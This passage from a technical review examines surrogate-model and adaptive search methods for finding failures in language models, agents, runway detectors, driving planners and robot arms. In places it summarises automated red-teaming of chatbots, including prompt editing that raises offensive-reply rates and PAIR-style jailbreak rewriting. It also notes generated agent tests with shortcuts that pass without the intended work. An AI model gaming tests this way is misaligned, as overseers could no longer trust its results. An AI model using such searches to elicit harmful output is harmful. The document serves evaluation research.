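| Random | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Classifier ranking | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Surrogate | 50.6% | 40.4% |
| Surrogate with the rating as an input | 59.1% | 46.8% |

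Here the prompts with the worst ratings were less likely than average to produce a bad continuation, so a tester who picked the worst-rated prompts would have done worse than chance. The same rating still improved the surrogate by 8.5 points on toxicity, because a surrogate can learn from its first results how the rating relates to the score, even if the relationship is the reverse of what was expected.

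Lee and colleagues also tested two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each. In all nine of their comparisons, including those on the chatbots, the surrogate with the rating as an input beat the plain surrogate. It also beat the classifier ranking in eight and tied in the ninth. It makes sense for testers to give the surrogate any signal available before a run, such as a rating, a smaller model's score or other models' past results.

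The tester should also use that signal alone as a baseline. Beating random selection only shows that failures are predictable, and a much simpler method can often predict them too. For the office agent, that method might be to run the scenarios that a smaller model failed, starting with the worst. The surrogate is worth using only if it finds more failures than the simpler method does.

Lee and colleagues found the most failures by editing prompts. Word replacements chosen by the second Gaussian process raised the failure rate on the Bloom pool to 39.1%. The best competing generator, a language model fine-tuned on prompts that had already caused failures, reached 12.0% and first needed the chatbot's replies to all 1 million prompts in the pool. The main comparison includes no method that edits prompts without a surrogate, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the editing itself.

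All of these searches had thousands of queries. The results therefore show that a surrogate can learn what makes a chatbot misbehave when it has plenty of data, but not that it can do so with only the few dozen runs available when a test is expensive.

### Predicting 78 mathematical capabilities

Afkanpour and colleagues' setup is closer to that situation, since each run is a batch of about 109 problems and only 78 runs are possible. They aimed to predict a model's score on capabilities it hadn't been tested on, rather than to find failures.

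OpenAI's o3-mini was first scored on all 78 capabilities, and half of them were set aside as a test set. The surrogate started with two random capabilities from the other half and added more one at a time. One version chose each addition by the largest-variance rule, and the other chose the capability that would most reduce total variance. The surrogate's prediction error on the test set was measured after each addition.

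The prediction error fell at a similar pace under both rules. The second rule reduced the average standard deviation faster, and Afkanpour and colleagues saw much the same with other models. That faster reduction is close to guaranteed, because the second rule picks whichever run reduces the variance most. A surrogate's standard deviation can fall this way without its predictions becoming more accurate. The second rule reduced the prediction error faster only on an artificial wave function, with 32 candidate points and 200 repetitions.

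Afkanpour and colleagues describe no comparison with random selection, so their experiment doesn't measure savings. Skipping half the capabilities would cut the number of problems from 8,529 to roughly 4,300, but testing a random half might have worked just as well. They also describe no comparison with the simplest prediction, guessing the average score for every capability.

Their published scores give some reason to doubt that the surrogate would beat that guess by much. Capabilities in the same area tend to have similar embeddings, so the surrogate would predict similar scores for them. Within algebra, however, o3-mini solved 97% of abstract algebra problems but 50% of those on exponential and logarithmic equations. The older o1-mini solved 44% of polynomial factorization problems but 1% of those on symmetric polynomials.

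### Searching without a surrogate

Testers can also let earlier results guide the search without using a kernel. A different team, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, does this with a tree of test questions. The method, which dates from February 2026, works as follows:

1. Run questions from an existing benchmark until the target model has failed several. These failures are the first branches of the tree.
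2. Choose between looking for a new topic and making a small change to an earlier question.
3. Move down the tree. At each fork, take the question whose descendants have failed most often, with a bonus for questions that have few descendants so far.
4. Have a language model write a new question from that point, using web search and Python to work out the correct answer.
5. Run it on the target, and update the failure counts of all its ancestors.

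The formula in step 3 has the same form as UCB1, which ProEval uses to choose topics. The main difference from a surrogate is that a failure in ProbeLLM raises the priority of the questions it descends from, but not of a nearly identical question on another branch. A kernel would raise the prediction for that question too, but the tree doesn't need an embedding in which similar questions fail together.

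Across 12 target models and five benchmarks, between 31% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR. AutoDetect has language models play examiner, questioner and assessor, and PAIR keeps rewriting a prompt until it succeeds. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for all three methods, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B.

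| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

ProbeLLM ranked first on every benchmark, but the comparison tested only one small model, which makes many mistakes anyway. The ranking also depends on what the tester wants. PAIR's rate in the table is low because it includes the failed attempts before each success, but 89% to 99% of its attacks eventually succeeded, depending on the benchmark. That might be enough for a tester who needs one failure from each starting point.

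The comparison doesn't show how much the tree contributes. Measuring that would require a control in which the same generator writes questions with the same tools but picks its starting points at random, like the control in ProEval. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that going deeper into the tree raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. But they found no consistent relationship between the error rate and the balance of new topics and small changes, which is one of the main things the search controls. Much of the result may be due to a strong generator.

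The comparison also lacks a kernel surrogate, and ProbeLLM's error rates can't be compared with ProEval's because the targets, starting questions and grading all differ. Each ProbeLLM test cost less than $0.10 on average, including writing and grading the question. A tester can afford a thousand tests at that price, so reducing the number of runs is hardly worth the effort.

### Agent tasks

Savings would matter more for agent tests. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to agents. It tested 22 configurations, combining 15 models with seven harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), and started from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. The tasks included editing code, working with spreadsheets and handling customer service requests.

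ProbeAgent chooses tests without predicting which ones will fail. While exploring, it builds each new task in the category with the fewest valid tests so far. When the agent being tested makes a new kind of error, a language model proposes a cause, and ProbeAgent builds three "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the rest. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result to a file. After three attempts to build siblings, ProbeAgent returns to exploring.

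ProbeAgent's search collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments. One run can contribute several failures, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Huang, Ma and colleagues report no comparison with random task selection or any other search method, so ProbeAgent doesn't measure savings.

It does offer unusual evidence on an assumption that every surrogate makes, namely that a failure on one task says something about similar tasks. Of the 119 proposed causes that reached sibling testing, 94 had at least three valid siblings. The results for those 94 were:

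| Did the same error recur? | Number of proposed causes |
|---|---|
| In none of the siblings | 48 |
| In some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| In at least two thirds | 20 |

So about half of the errors never came back, even in tasks built to provoke them. This test is stricter than a surrogate needs, because a surrogate only requires similar tasks to fail more often than average, whether or not the agent repeats the same mistake. The language model may also have misidentified the cause. But the result suggests that a surrogate for agents should give a single failure fairly little weight when predicting its neighbors. It would be sensible to repeat the run or try a sibling before running many tests nearby.

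The results also bear on borrowing data from other models, as ProEval does. Huang, Ma and colleagues sorted the failures into 565 groups by cause, and only 27 groups contained failures from more than one agent configuration. The overlap is small partly because the groups are narrow, averaging about two failures each, and because each search generated its own tasks. Four of the nine pairs of configurations that differed only in harness or model version shared a group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. Past results from a closely related agent therefore seem much more useful than results from an unrelated one.

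Writing new tests of agents is also harder than writing new question-answering tests. ProbeAgent's builder made 1,451 attempts to write a task. Automatic checks, which mostly tested whether a reference solution passed and doing nothing failed, rejected 349 of them, and a reviewing model rejected another 638. In 565 attempts, the reviewer found a shortcut that would have earned a pass without the intended work. A surrogate that learned from such tests would model the tests' defects along with the agent's behavior.

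Each run in the surrogate experiments above was a single question, a single reply or a batch of math problems. None of the experiments used a long agent task or a test of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Runs in ProbeAgent's replays were much larger, averaging between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens depending on the configuration.

ProEval's result on GSM8K gives a rough idea of what a surrogate might save on a test as expensive as Zero Energy. Finding the first failure about eight runs sooner would save about $1,300 and five days at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run. But ProEval started with results from other models. Running even three earlier models on 100 such tasks would cost about $50,000, so a tester would save money only if they already had those results.

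## Savings measured on aircraft vision, driving and robots

Surrogates have a longer record on machines than on language models, and machines are easier to model. A few physical settings, such as speeds, angles and distances, describe the whole scenario. The kernel can use these settings directly, and small changes in them usually cause small changes in what the machine does. Runs are also slow, so skipping some saves useful time. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), simulating one driving scenario realistically took between tens of seconds and several minutes. On a real robot, a person also has to put the objects back after every trial.

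Describing a scenario with so few settings can make the search miss failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that adaptive driving tests assume someone has already defined the settings. If weather isn't one of them, the search can't find a failure that happens only in fog.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues tested a network designed to find a runway in the image from an aircraft's front camera. They varied the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Their operating distribution centers the glide slope on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and gives more weight to short distances.

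Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure rate, so they first tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure rate. *Representative* has one large failure region, shaped like the one they had observed in the detector. *Squares* has two separate square regions, and *Mixture* has three rounded ones.

The surrogate was compared with two random methods. Plain Monte Carlo draws configurations from the operating distribution and counts the failures. Population Monte Carlo also draws at random, but gradually shifts toward areas where it has found failures. Both random methods had 252,500 runs per repetition. The surrogate's estimate settled within 1,000 runs on every problem, and in closer to 100 on Representative and Squares. Plain Monte Carlo produced no estimate on Representative.

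The Representative problem is an extreme case, though. Failures fill about a third of its input range, so a tester who spread runs evenly over the range would find one almost immediately. But the operating distribution almost never reaches that third. The failure rate implied by the problem's definition is below one in 20 million, so 252,500 draws from the operating distribution were unlikely to include a failure.

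A more useful comparison keeps the same Gaussian process and changes only how the 999 runs are chosen. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability:

| Problem | Chosen with the surrogate | Uniform random | Even grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.7% | 26% | 58% |
| Squares | 0.7% | 17% | 26% |
| Mixture | 0.1% | 5% | 0.3% |

Choosing runs with the surrogate cut the error by a factor of 23 to 40 compared with uniform random runs, but on Mixture the grid did nearly as well as the surrogate. All three problems are noise-free, so a single run near a boundary shows for certain which side of the boundary that point is on.

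Besides testing each acquisition rule alone on Squares, Moss and colleagues removed one rule at a time, again with 90 runs:

| Rule removed | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 32% | 10% |
| Sampling of predicted failures | 19% | 18% |
| Exploration | 44% | 25% |

Removing exploration worsened the results most. Combining exploration with just one of the other rules gave a larger error than exploration alone, though with only five repetitions this may be chance.

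On the runway detector, the method found 571 failures in 999 runs, spread across several separate regions. Drawing 999 runs from the operating distribution would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, and it settled after just over 400 runs. If that estimate is right, random testing would need about 17,000 runs, roughly 40 times as many, to reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the failure rate.

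Nobody has checked that the estimate is correct. Moss and colleagues ran the Monte Carlo methods only on the artificial problems, and an estimate can converge to the wrong value if the surrogate has missed a region where the system fails. They also stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating distribution. The developers were using the work to supplement the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

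### A driving planner with a complete failure map

Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, ran a full grid first so that results could be checked. Their planner overtakes or follows a slower vehicle on a highway. The grid covered 1,331 combinations of the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. The car left the road in 56 combinations, and the planner found no solution in 52.

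The Gaussian-process searches typically needed fewer than 100 runs to find each kind of failure, which Awasthi and colleagues present as an order of magnitude fewer than the grid. But the experiment doesn't show a saving over random testing. Drawing from the grid at random would find at least one failure of each of the two kinds after 36 runs on average, so a tester who wants only that has no reason to run the whole grid.

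Some searches did much worse than random draws. One version greedily picked the configuration most likely to beat the highest score so far. In five of ten searches, it had not found both kinds of failure after 150 runs. Random draws would do that badly about 0.3% of the time.

With six inputs and a grid of 19,800 runs, one search took 472 runs to find a case where the planner had no solution. Such cases fill 3.6% of the grid, so random draws would need about 27 runs on average. The search was slow partly because its score rewarded large sideways movement. A car whose planner finds no solution never moves, so the surrogate predicted that those configurations were safe. Alternating the score between sideways movement and a pass/fail record of the planner's solver made the search faster and more consistent.

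### Mixing cheap and expensive driving tests

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at the driverless-car company Waymo used a surrogate to divide their compute between less and more compute-intensive runs. They started from 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. They scored each stretch by how close the car came to a collision, and set the threshold so that 1% of the stretches, about 449, counted as failures. A neural network reduced each scene to 12 numbers for the Gaussian process.

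The low-fidelity simulator was the full simulator run with 5 continuations instead of 32, which took 5/32 of the compute. The surrogate treats a 5-continuation score as the 32-continuation score plus an error, and models the error with its own Gaussian process. If p is the predicted probability that a stretch fails, the acquisition rule picks the run predicted to reduce the average of p(1 − p) most per unit of compute. A stretch with a 50% chance of failing adds 0.25 to the sum being averaged, compared with about 0.01 for a stretch with a 1% chance.

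Each search used the equivalent of 50 full runs to train the surrogate. It then drew 2,246 stretches for full runs, favoring those with a high predicted chance of failure.

| How the training runs were chosen | Cheap runs allowed | Share of all failures found | Relative variance of the failure rate (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | No | 5% | 13.5 |
| At random | No | 37% | 5.7 |
| With the surrogate | No | 39% | 1.0 |
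| At random | Yes | 46% | 1.4 |
| With the surrogate | Yes | 51% | 0.9 |

Sinha and colleagues report that the full method finds ten times as many failures as random testing and makes the variance of the failure-rate estimate 15 times smaller. Most of the extra failures come from using a surrogate, not from choosing its training runs. A surrogate trained on random runs already found 37% of the failures. Choosing the runs added only two percentage points when all of them were full runs, and five when some were runs that needed less compute. Choosing the runs improved the failure-rate estimate far more, cutting its variance by 83% with full runs alone.

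The 15-fold figure is too high. The baseline's relative variance is 13.5 on the table's scale, but the standard formula gives 4.4 for 2,246 plain random draws at a failure rate of 1%. The baseline's variance is probably higher because it assigned random scores to the stretches and sampled by those scores. Compared with plain random draws, the reduction is about fivefold.

Sinha and colleagues also included a simple baseline of the kind missing from ProEval's fixed-pool search. It favored stretches where earlier versions of the planner had performed poorly, and it found only 5% of the failures, no better than random. In this case, the surrogate learned something that past results alone did not provide.

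SimFusion, from November 2026, uses two simulators that really do differ, one simple and one realistic. Before the search starts, Sorokin and colleagues run a sample of scenarios in both and train a classifier to predict where the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, an evolutionary algorithm proposes new scenarios by recombining and altering the worst ones so far. Scenarios where the classifier predicts agreement go to the simple simulator, and the rest go to the realistic one.

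In the same amount of time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the realistic simulator, and 1.6 times as many as one that used a surrogate to predict results. It also did better than choosing the simulator at random, so the classifier's predictions helped. These results cover three scenarios with at most 11 inputs. The simple simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the realistic one, which limits how much time any method that switches between them can save.

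*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the surrogate's predictions with results from a simulator that takes fewer resources to run. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average score of 0.4 for a few scenarios near a candidate, and the same scenarios average 0.3 in this simulator. If a larger set of nearby scenarios averages 0.5 in the simulator, the first few were probably milder than is typical near the candidate. With a weight of 0.8 on the simulator results, the prediction rises to 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.56.

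This method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest competing method. One of its driving tests describes each scenario with 384 numbers, as many as in a small text embedding. But Parashar and colleagues used neural networks as surrogates, partly because Gaussian processes work poorly with so many inputs.

### Robot arms

Changing the task on a real robot can mean rearranging objects or even swapping the robot. Suppose a trial takes one minute and a change of task takes ten. Sixty trials take 11 hours if the task changes before every trial, but two hours if they run in six blocks of ten with one change before each block. A selection rule that ignores switching time could easily waste more time than it saves.

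Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, therefore include cost when choosing which policy (the trained program that controls the robot) to test next and on which task. Their surrogate is a small neural network that predicts a range of likely results, using the wording of the tasks to estimate which ones are similar. The acquisition rule favors trials for which slightly different versions of the network give different predictions, while accounting for cost.

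Anwar and colleagues summarize the benefit as a "50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed budget, presumably meaning that the error of those estimates halved. They don't name the comparison method in that summary, so it doesn't establish a 50% saving over random choice.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, July 2026) makes that comparison directly. The researchers had a robot arm pick up a block, set a cup upright, and put a block in a pot. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera position, and ran every feasible combination, for a total of 2,331 trials. They then replayed the results to see how quickly different methods could predict the results for every combination.

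The guided searches had a budget of 100 trials, the first 30 chosen at random, and typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to match its best accuracy. Guided and random testing both used a surrogate to make predictions, so the gain comes from how the trials were chosen. A trial takes about a minute, so the tester saves 20 to 40 minutes per task.

Gaussian processes did well on prediction error, but a group of four neural networks did best overall. Liao and colleagues also found that the effects of camera position and table height are roughly additive, so a sum of separate kernels, one for each setting, would suit such a robot.

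### Which savings carry over to language models

*AutoODD* (2025) describes Lee and colleagues' search for offensive replies as a design that could transfer to physical tests. Expecting the savings from physical tests to transfer to language models is riskier, because the conditions differ:

| Condition | Runway, driving and robot tests | Language-model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the Gaussian process | 2 to 12 | Often hundreds, unless the tester compresses the embedding |
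| Effect of a small change | Usually small, except at a sharp boundary | Often gradual for numeric settings, hard to predict for wording |
| Noise | Little or none in most of these experiments | Often large, so a configuration may need dozens of attempts |
| True failure region | Known for the driving planner, the Waymo pool and the robot arm | Known only for sets that are cheap enough to run in full |
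| Operating distribution | A formula or a large log | At best a log of real use |

The runway detector's 40-fold saving is the least likely to carry over. It depends on failures forming solid blocks in a space with only two inputs, which 999 runs can cover densely. If results are noisy and each configuration needs 30 attempts, 999 runs cover only 33 configurations.

But noise alone doesn't rule out a large saving. Moss and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that receives noisy readings of its own position. One type of failure occurred in 0.041% of ordinary runs and in about 9% of the runs that the surrogate chose. That problem had only one input, the agent's starting position.

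Numeric settings of an agent test are the closest match to these conditions. The number of documents in the office example is one such setting, and Gamage's results suggest that violations can increase gradually as a conversation gets longer. A tester who varies two or three such settings within one scenario could reasonably hope for a saving like the robot arm's. On a test as expensive as Zero Energy, 20 to 40 fewer runs would save $3,360 to $6,720 and, if the runs are done one after another, 13 to 26 days. Repeated attempts would raise the cost of both methods.

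For a large pool of logged prompts, the Waymo study is a better guide, since it also used compressed embeddings of recorded situations. Testers can get its main gain without repeatedly refitting the surrogate, by running a random sample all at once, fitting a surrogate to the results, and using it to pick later tests. But Sinha and colleagues' method needs a numerical score, such as time to collision, whereas many language-model tests record only a pass or a failure.

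The saving from running fewer continuations should carry over most directly to agents, because running 5 continuations instead of 32 is the same as giving an agent 5 attempts instead of 30. Replacing the agent with a smaller model is less certain to work. Two driving simulators imitate the same physics, but even closely related agents often failed for different reasons in ProbeAgent's results.

Measuring the saving on agents would require a complete map like the robot arm's. At Zero Energy's median cost per run, 2,331 runs would cost about $390,000. At the average cost per run for ordinary agent tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, they would cost about $4,300, which many research teams could afford.

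## Failures missed because the surrogate assumes smooth behavior

A surrogate can make a wrong prediction with high confidence for a configuration that nobody has run if the score changes faster than the kernel assumes. This creates a blind spot, a part of the failure region that the search skips because the surrogate predicts it is safe.

### The same two runs with a longer length-scale

In the two-run example, the office agent scores 0.1 with no documents and 0.5 with 20. The failure threshold is 0.6 and the length-scale is 10 documents, or one unit of input. Suppose the tester changes only the length-scale, to 30 documents, and predicts the score at 10 documents again:

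1. The kernel value between the two runs rises from 0.135 to exp(−4/18) = 0.801.
2. The kernel value between 10 documents and each run rises from 0.607 to exp(−1/18) = 0.946.
3. Each run gets a weight of 0.946 / (1.01 + 0.801) = 0.522, and the prediction is 0.522 × 0.6 = 0.313.
4. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.9460 × 0.5224 = 0.0116, and the standard deviation is 0.108.

| Kernel | Prediction | Standard deviation | Upper 95% limit | Straddle | U |
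|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, 10 documents | 0.318 | 0.598 | 1.49 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Squared-exponential, 30 documents | 0.313 | 0.108 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 2.66 |
| Matérn 1/2, 30 documents | 0.282 | 0.571 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The prediction barely changes, but from the same two results the surrogate now rules out a configuration that was worth testing. The straddle rule selects 50 documents instead, and the engineers' rule treats 10 documents as settled because U is above 2. An interval of three standard deviations would still reach 0.64 and leave 10 documents unsettled. With the more sensible signal variance of 0.0625, even that interval would reach only 0.39.

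The last row shows one remedy: a rougher kernel with the same long length-scale restores almost all the uncertainty. However, each run then provides much less information about nearby settings. Under Matérn 1/2, two runs must be about five documents apart to bring the standard deviation between them down to 0.3, whereas under the squared-exponential kernel, two runs 20 documents apart bring it down to 0.108.

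### Why fitted length-scales come out too long

Testers usually let the software fit the length-scale rather than setting it to 30 documents by hand. With these two scores, the software would choose about 50 documents. The scores are only 1.7 times as likely under a length-scale of 50 documents as under one of 10, but the software then calculates every standard deviation as if 50 were certainly right.

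This problem gets worse when early tests find no failures. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves that if all the results are identical and the model assumes no noise, the fitted length-scale is infinite and the surrogate has no uncertainty anywhere. This can happen after only two runs, and fitting the signal variance or the prior mean as well doesn't prevent it.

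Assuming some noise makes the problem less extreme but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the office agent scores exactly 0 in both runs, with a prior mean of 0 and a noise variance of 0.01. The fitted length-scale is still infinite, every kernel value is 1, and the standard deviation is 0.07 at every document count. The upper 95% limit is 0.14 all the way to 200 documents, so two passes are enough to make the whole pool look safe.

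The error can then sustain itself. With a long length-scale, the surrogate rules out most of the untested pool, so the search runs its next tests elsewhere. If the results match the surrogate's predictions, refitting is unlikely to shorten the length-scale. Only a result that contradicts those predictions would shorten it, and the search is avoiding the tests most likely to produce one.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, describe a function that is nearly a straight line except for one bump, which contains the highest value. Samples from the straight part make the function appear smooth, so the search settles on a lower peak. They attribute this failure to the kernel rather than the fitting method. An ordinary kernel assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, so samples from one region determine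 the length-scale for the whole function.

### What the theory guarantees

Vazquez and Bect (2007) prove in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* that expected improvement eventually places runs arbitrarily close to every point if the kernel is suitable and its settings stay fixed. The result assumes unlimited runs, so it doesn't guarantee that a search with 60 runs will get close to every failure.

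Refitting the settings removes even this guarantee. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves that there are smooth functions on which expected improvement with fitted settings will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never get near the best value. Here the culprit is the signal variance. With V for the table of kernel values at signal variance 1, and residuals r measured from the estimated mean, the usual estimate is

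s² = rᵀV⁻¹r / n

For a fixed length-scale, the numerator of this fraction can't exceed a limit set by the true function, however many runs there are. The estimated signal variance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so after 100 runs the signal standard deviation is at most a tenth of its limit after one run. The surrogate's uncertainty about an unexplored gap shrinks merely because the search has made many runs elsewhere.

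Bull's counterexamples are flat over whole intervals, and a Gaussian process gives such functions probability zero. Safety scores often look like this, with long stretches of zeros. Bull restores the guarantee with two changes. The first is to leave out the division by n, which requires extra exploration. The second applies when every run has returned the same score, so that expected improvement is zero everywhere. The search must then still spread out over the whole space, for instance by choosing at random.

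Later work tries to keep the confidence intervals themselves valid. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the standard bounds no longer hold when the kernel cannot represent the true function. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) widens them separately in each region, using a term

ε√(N/λ)

where N is the number of runs in the region, λ is the ridge constant and ε is the largest gap between the true function and the best approximation the kernel allows. A tester would have to know ε, and it can be large. If an agent's score jumps from 0.05 to 0.9, every continuous function is wrong by at least 0.425 somewhere near the jump.

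### Shorter and averaged length-scales

When the length-scale is uncertain, one can average the predictions over many plausible values or use the most cautious value that the data allow. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, compared both approaches with ordinary fitting. Their cautious version finds a range of settings that holds 95% of the probability given the data, then computes the standard deviation with the shortest length-scales in that range.

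One study counted how often new data fell more than 1.41 standard deviations from the model's prediction. If the model were right, this would happen about 16% of the time.

| Data set (training points) | Fitted settings | Averaged settings | Cautious settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices (50) | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices (450) | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality (200) | 4% | 4% | 1% |
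| Sarcos robot arm (850) | 98% | 76% | 8% |

Averaging helped only a little on the two data sets where fitting failed badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues saw the same in their bump example, where the averaged intervals still missed the true function. The cautious settings did much better, but they still failed with 450 house prices. Noise in the new data, which the intervals don't account for, probably caused some of the misses.

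Once the tester has worked out the range of settings, the cautious version takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The larger burden is the extra test runs, because wider intervals leave more of the pool undecided. The proven bound is also so wide that Capone and colleagues replaced its multiplier with a conventional one in their experiments, which means the proof no longer applies. Ordinary practice hasn't changed much. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), a paper on safe control, still describes the typical procedure as fitting the settings and then holding them fixed while computing the bounds.

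Berkenkamp and colleagues shorten the length-scales gradually instead. In the simplest version, the search uses the fitted length-scale or a steadily falling cap, whichever is shorter, so it starts as an ordinary search and explores more as the cap falls. With the squared-exponential kernel, halving every length-scale can double the amount left to learn for each setting, which multiplies it by 8 for three settings and by 1,024 for ten. The cap is therefore practical for a test with two or three numeric settings, but with a long embedding it would soon turn the search into random sampling.

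If a test begins with a string of passes, it is sensible to wait until the scores vary before refitting the length-scale.

### Failures narrower than the gaps between runs

Even with a good length-scale, the surrogate can't reveal a failure that doesn't affect the scores at the tested configurations. Suppose the office agent scores 0.05 at both 100 and 120 documents, the length-scale is 20 documents and the signal variance is 0.0625. The surrogate predicts 0.055 at 110 documents, with an upper 95% limit of 0.15. If the agent breaks the rule every time between 105 and 115 documents, the prediction and upper limit are still the same. The variance formula doesn't use the scores, and the spike doesn't affect the scores at 100 and 120 documents anyway.

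An argument by Bull shows that no acquisition rule can fully avoid this problem. Divide the pool into 120 blocks and suppose that one of them may contain a failure, while every other configuration scores 0. Sixty runs can test at most 60 blocks. Until a run hits the failure, every score is 0, which gives the rule no information about which block to try next. So for any rule, there is some block where it would miss the failure at least half the time.

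Bull also proves that, in this worst-case sense, no adaptive method improves faster with the number of runs than a fixed set of evenly spread runs. The surrogate has an advantage over evenly spread runs only when the score rises before it reaches the threshold.

Space-filling runs are therefore the way to catch narrow failures, but they cost more the narrower the failure the tester wants to rule out. With three numeric settings, a grid of 125 runs is certain to hit any failing block that spans a fifth of each range, and costs $21,000 at $168 a run. Catching a block that spans a twentieth of each range takes 8,000 runs, or about $1.3 million. Most testers will have to accept a coarse grid and add some random audit runs.

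### Sudden switches

An agent's behavior can also change all at once. For example, its software might drop the start of the prompt once the documents fill the context window, and the rule would disappear with it. The score could then jump from 0.05 to 0.9 when one more document is added, without passing through 0.5.

A Gaussian process models a sudden jump between passing and failing poorly. With a long length-scale, it smooths the jump into a gentle slope and misplaces the boundary. With a length-scale short enough to follow the jump, it becomes uncertain about the whole pool, as in the road-joining problem. When only one setting varies, the tester can instead keep halving the gap between a pass and a failure. Five more runs would narrow a gap of 20 documents to a single document. When several settings vary, the boundary is a surface, and halving one gap locates only one point on it.

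In October 2026, Betti and colleagues measured how much the smoothness assumption hurts Gaussian processes on three simulators with abrupt changes. They compared Gaussian processes with support vector machines, classifiers that learn only which side of the threshold each run fell on. The Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel, and they retuned its length-scales and smoothness after every batch so that the kernel could be rougher where that helped.

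A ball rolls over a hill between two valleys, and the question is which valley it ends up in. The three inputs are its starting speed, the friction and how strongly it bounces off the walls.

*Genetic switch.* A model of a circuit in bacteria settles into one of two stable states, depending on four chemical parameters.

In the dam-break problem, water floods over a hill, and the simulator measures how long unusually fast flow lasts. The four inputs include the water levels on either side and the roughness of the ground.

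They scored accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures that the model predicts. If both shares are 97%, F1 is 0.97.

| Simulator | Total runs | Gaussian process with the straddle rule | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 250 | Never reached 0.97 | Passed 0.97 |
| Genetic switch | 250 | Never reached 0.95 | The best one sometimes reached 0.99 |
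| Dam break | 200 | Struggled to reach acceptable accuracy | Clearly better |

The first two rows come from 200 repetitions and the third from 50. On the rolling ball, the Gaussian process did well with few runs and fell behind only when the target was a very accurate boundary. A tester with 60 runs might not notice the difference. The simulators had no noise. The comparison also includes no Gaussian-process classifier, so part of the gap may come from predicting a score instead of a class, rather than from using Gaussian processes.

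Classifiers can also miss failures. In artificial problems with strongly curved boundaries, Betti and colleagues found that choosing the points nearest the predicted boundary could miss entire stretches of it and, by one measure, did worse than random sampling. Spreading each batch along the boundary fixed much of that, but they say their method refines a region the first runs have already found and has no clear way to discover another. Since a classifier also ignores near misses, it makes sense to search with the numerical scores first and switch to a classifier only if those scores cluster near 0 and 1.

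A partitioned model keeps the scores but fits a separate surrogate to each part of the space. Treed Gaussian processes, for example, create the parts by splitting the space repeatedly. If a jump in the scores lies on the border between two parts, it need not shorten the length-scale in either. Betti and colleagues warn that the computation required grows with the number and complexity of the jumps. Each surrogate also has fewer runs to learn from.

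The trust regions of Ngo and colleagues have a similar benefit, since each region is a box with its own length-scales. But the surrogate for the whole space still determines where new boxes go and how everything outside them is classified. If that surrogate has smoothed over a narrow failure, a new box is unlikely to be placed there.

The grid method of Croci and colleagues splits the cells near the threshold and needs no kernel for the whole space. However, their analysis assumes a limit on how fast the true score can change, and a sudden switch in behavior violates that assumption. The method would also miss a spike that lies between the sampled points of a large cell, because it would not split that cell.

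### Is language-model behavior smooth enough?

A model's behavior may well vary smoothly with numeric settings such as conversation length, as Gamage's results suggest, but small changes of wording can change its answer completely.

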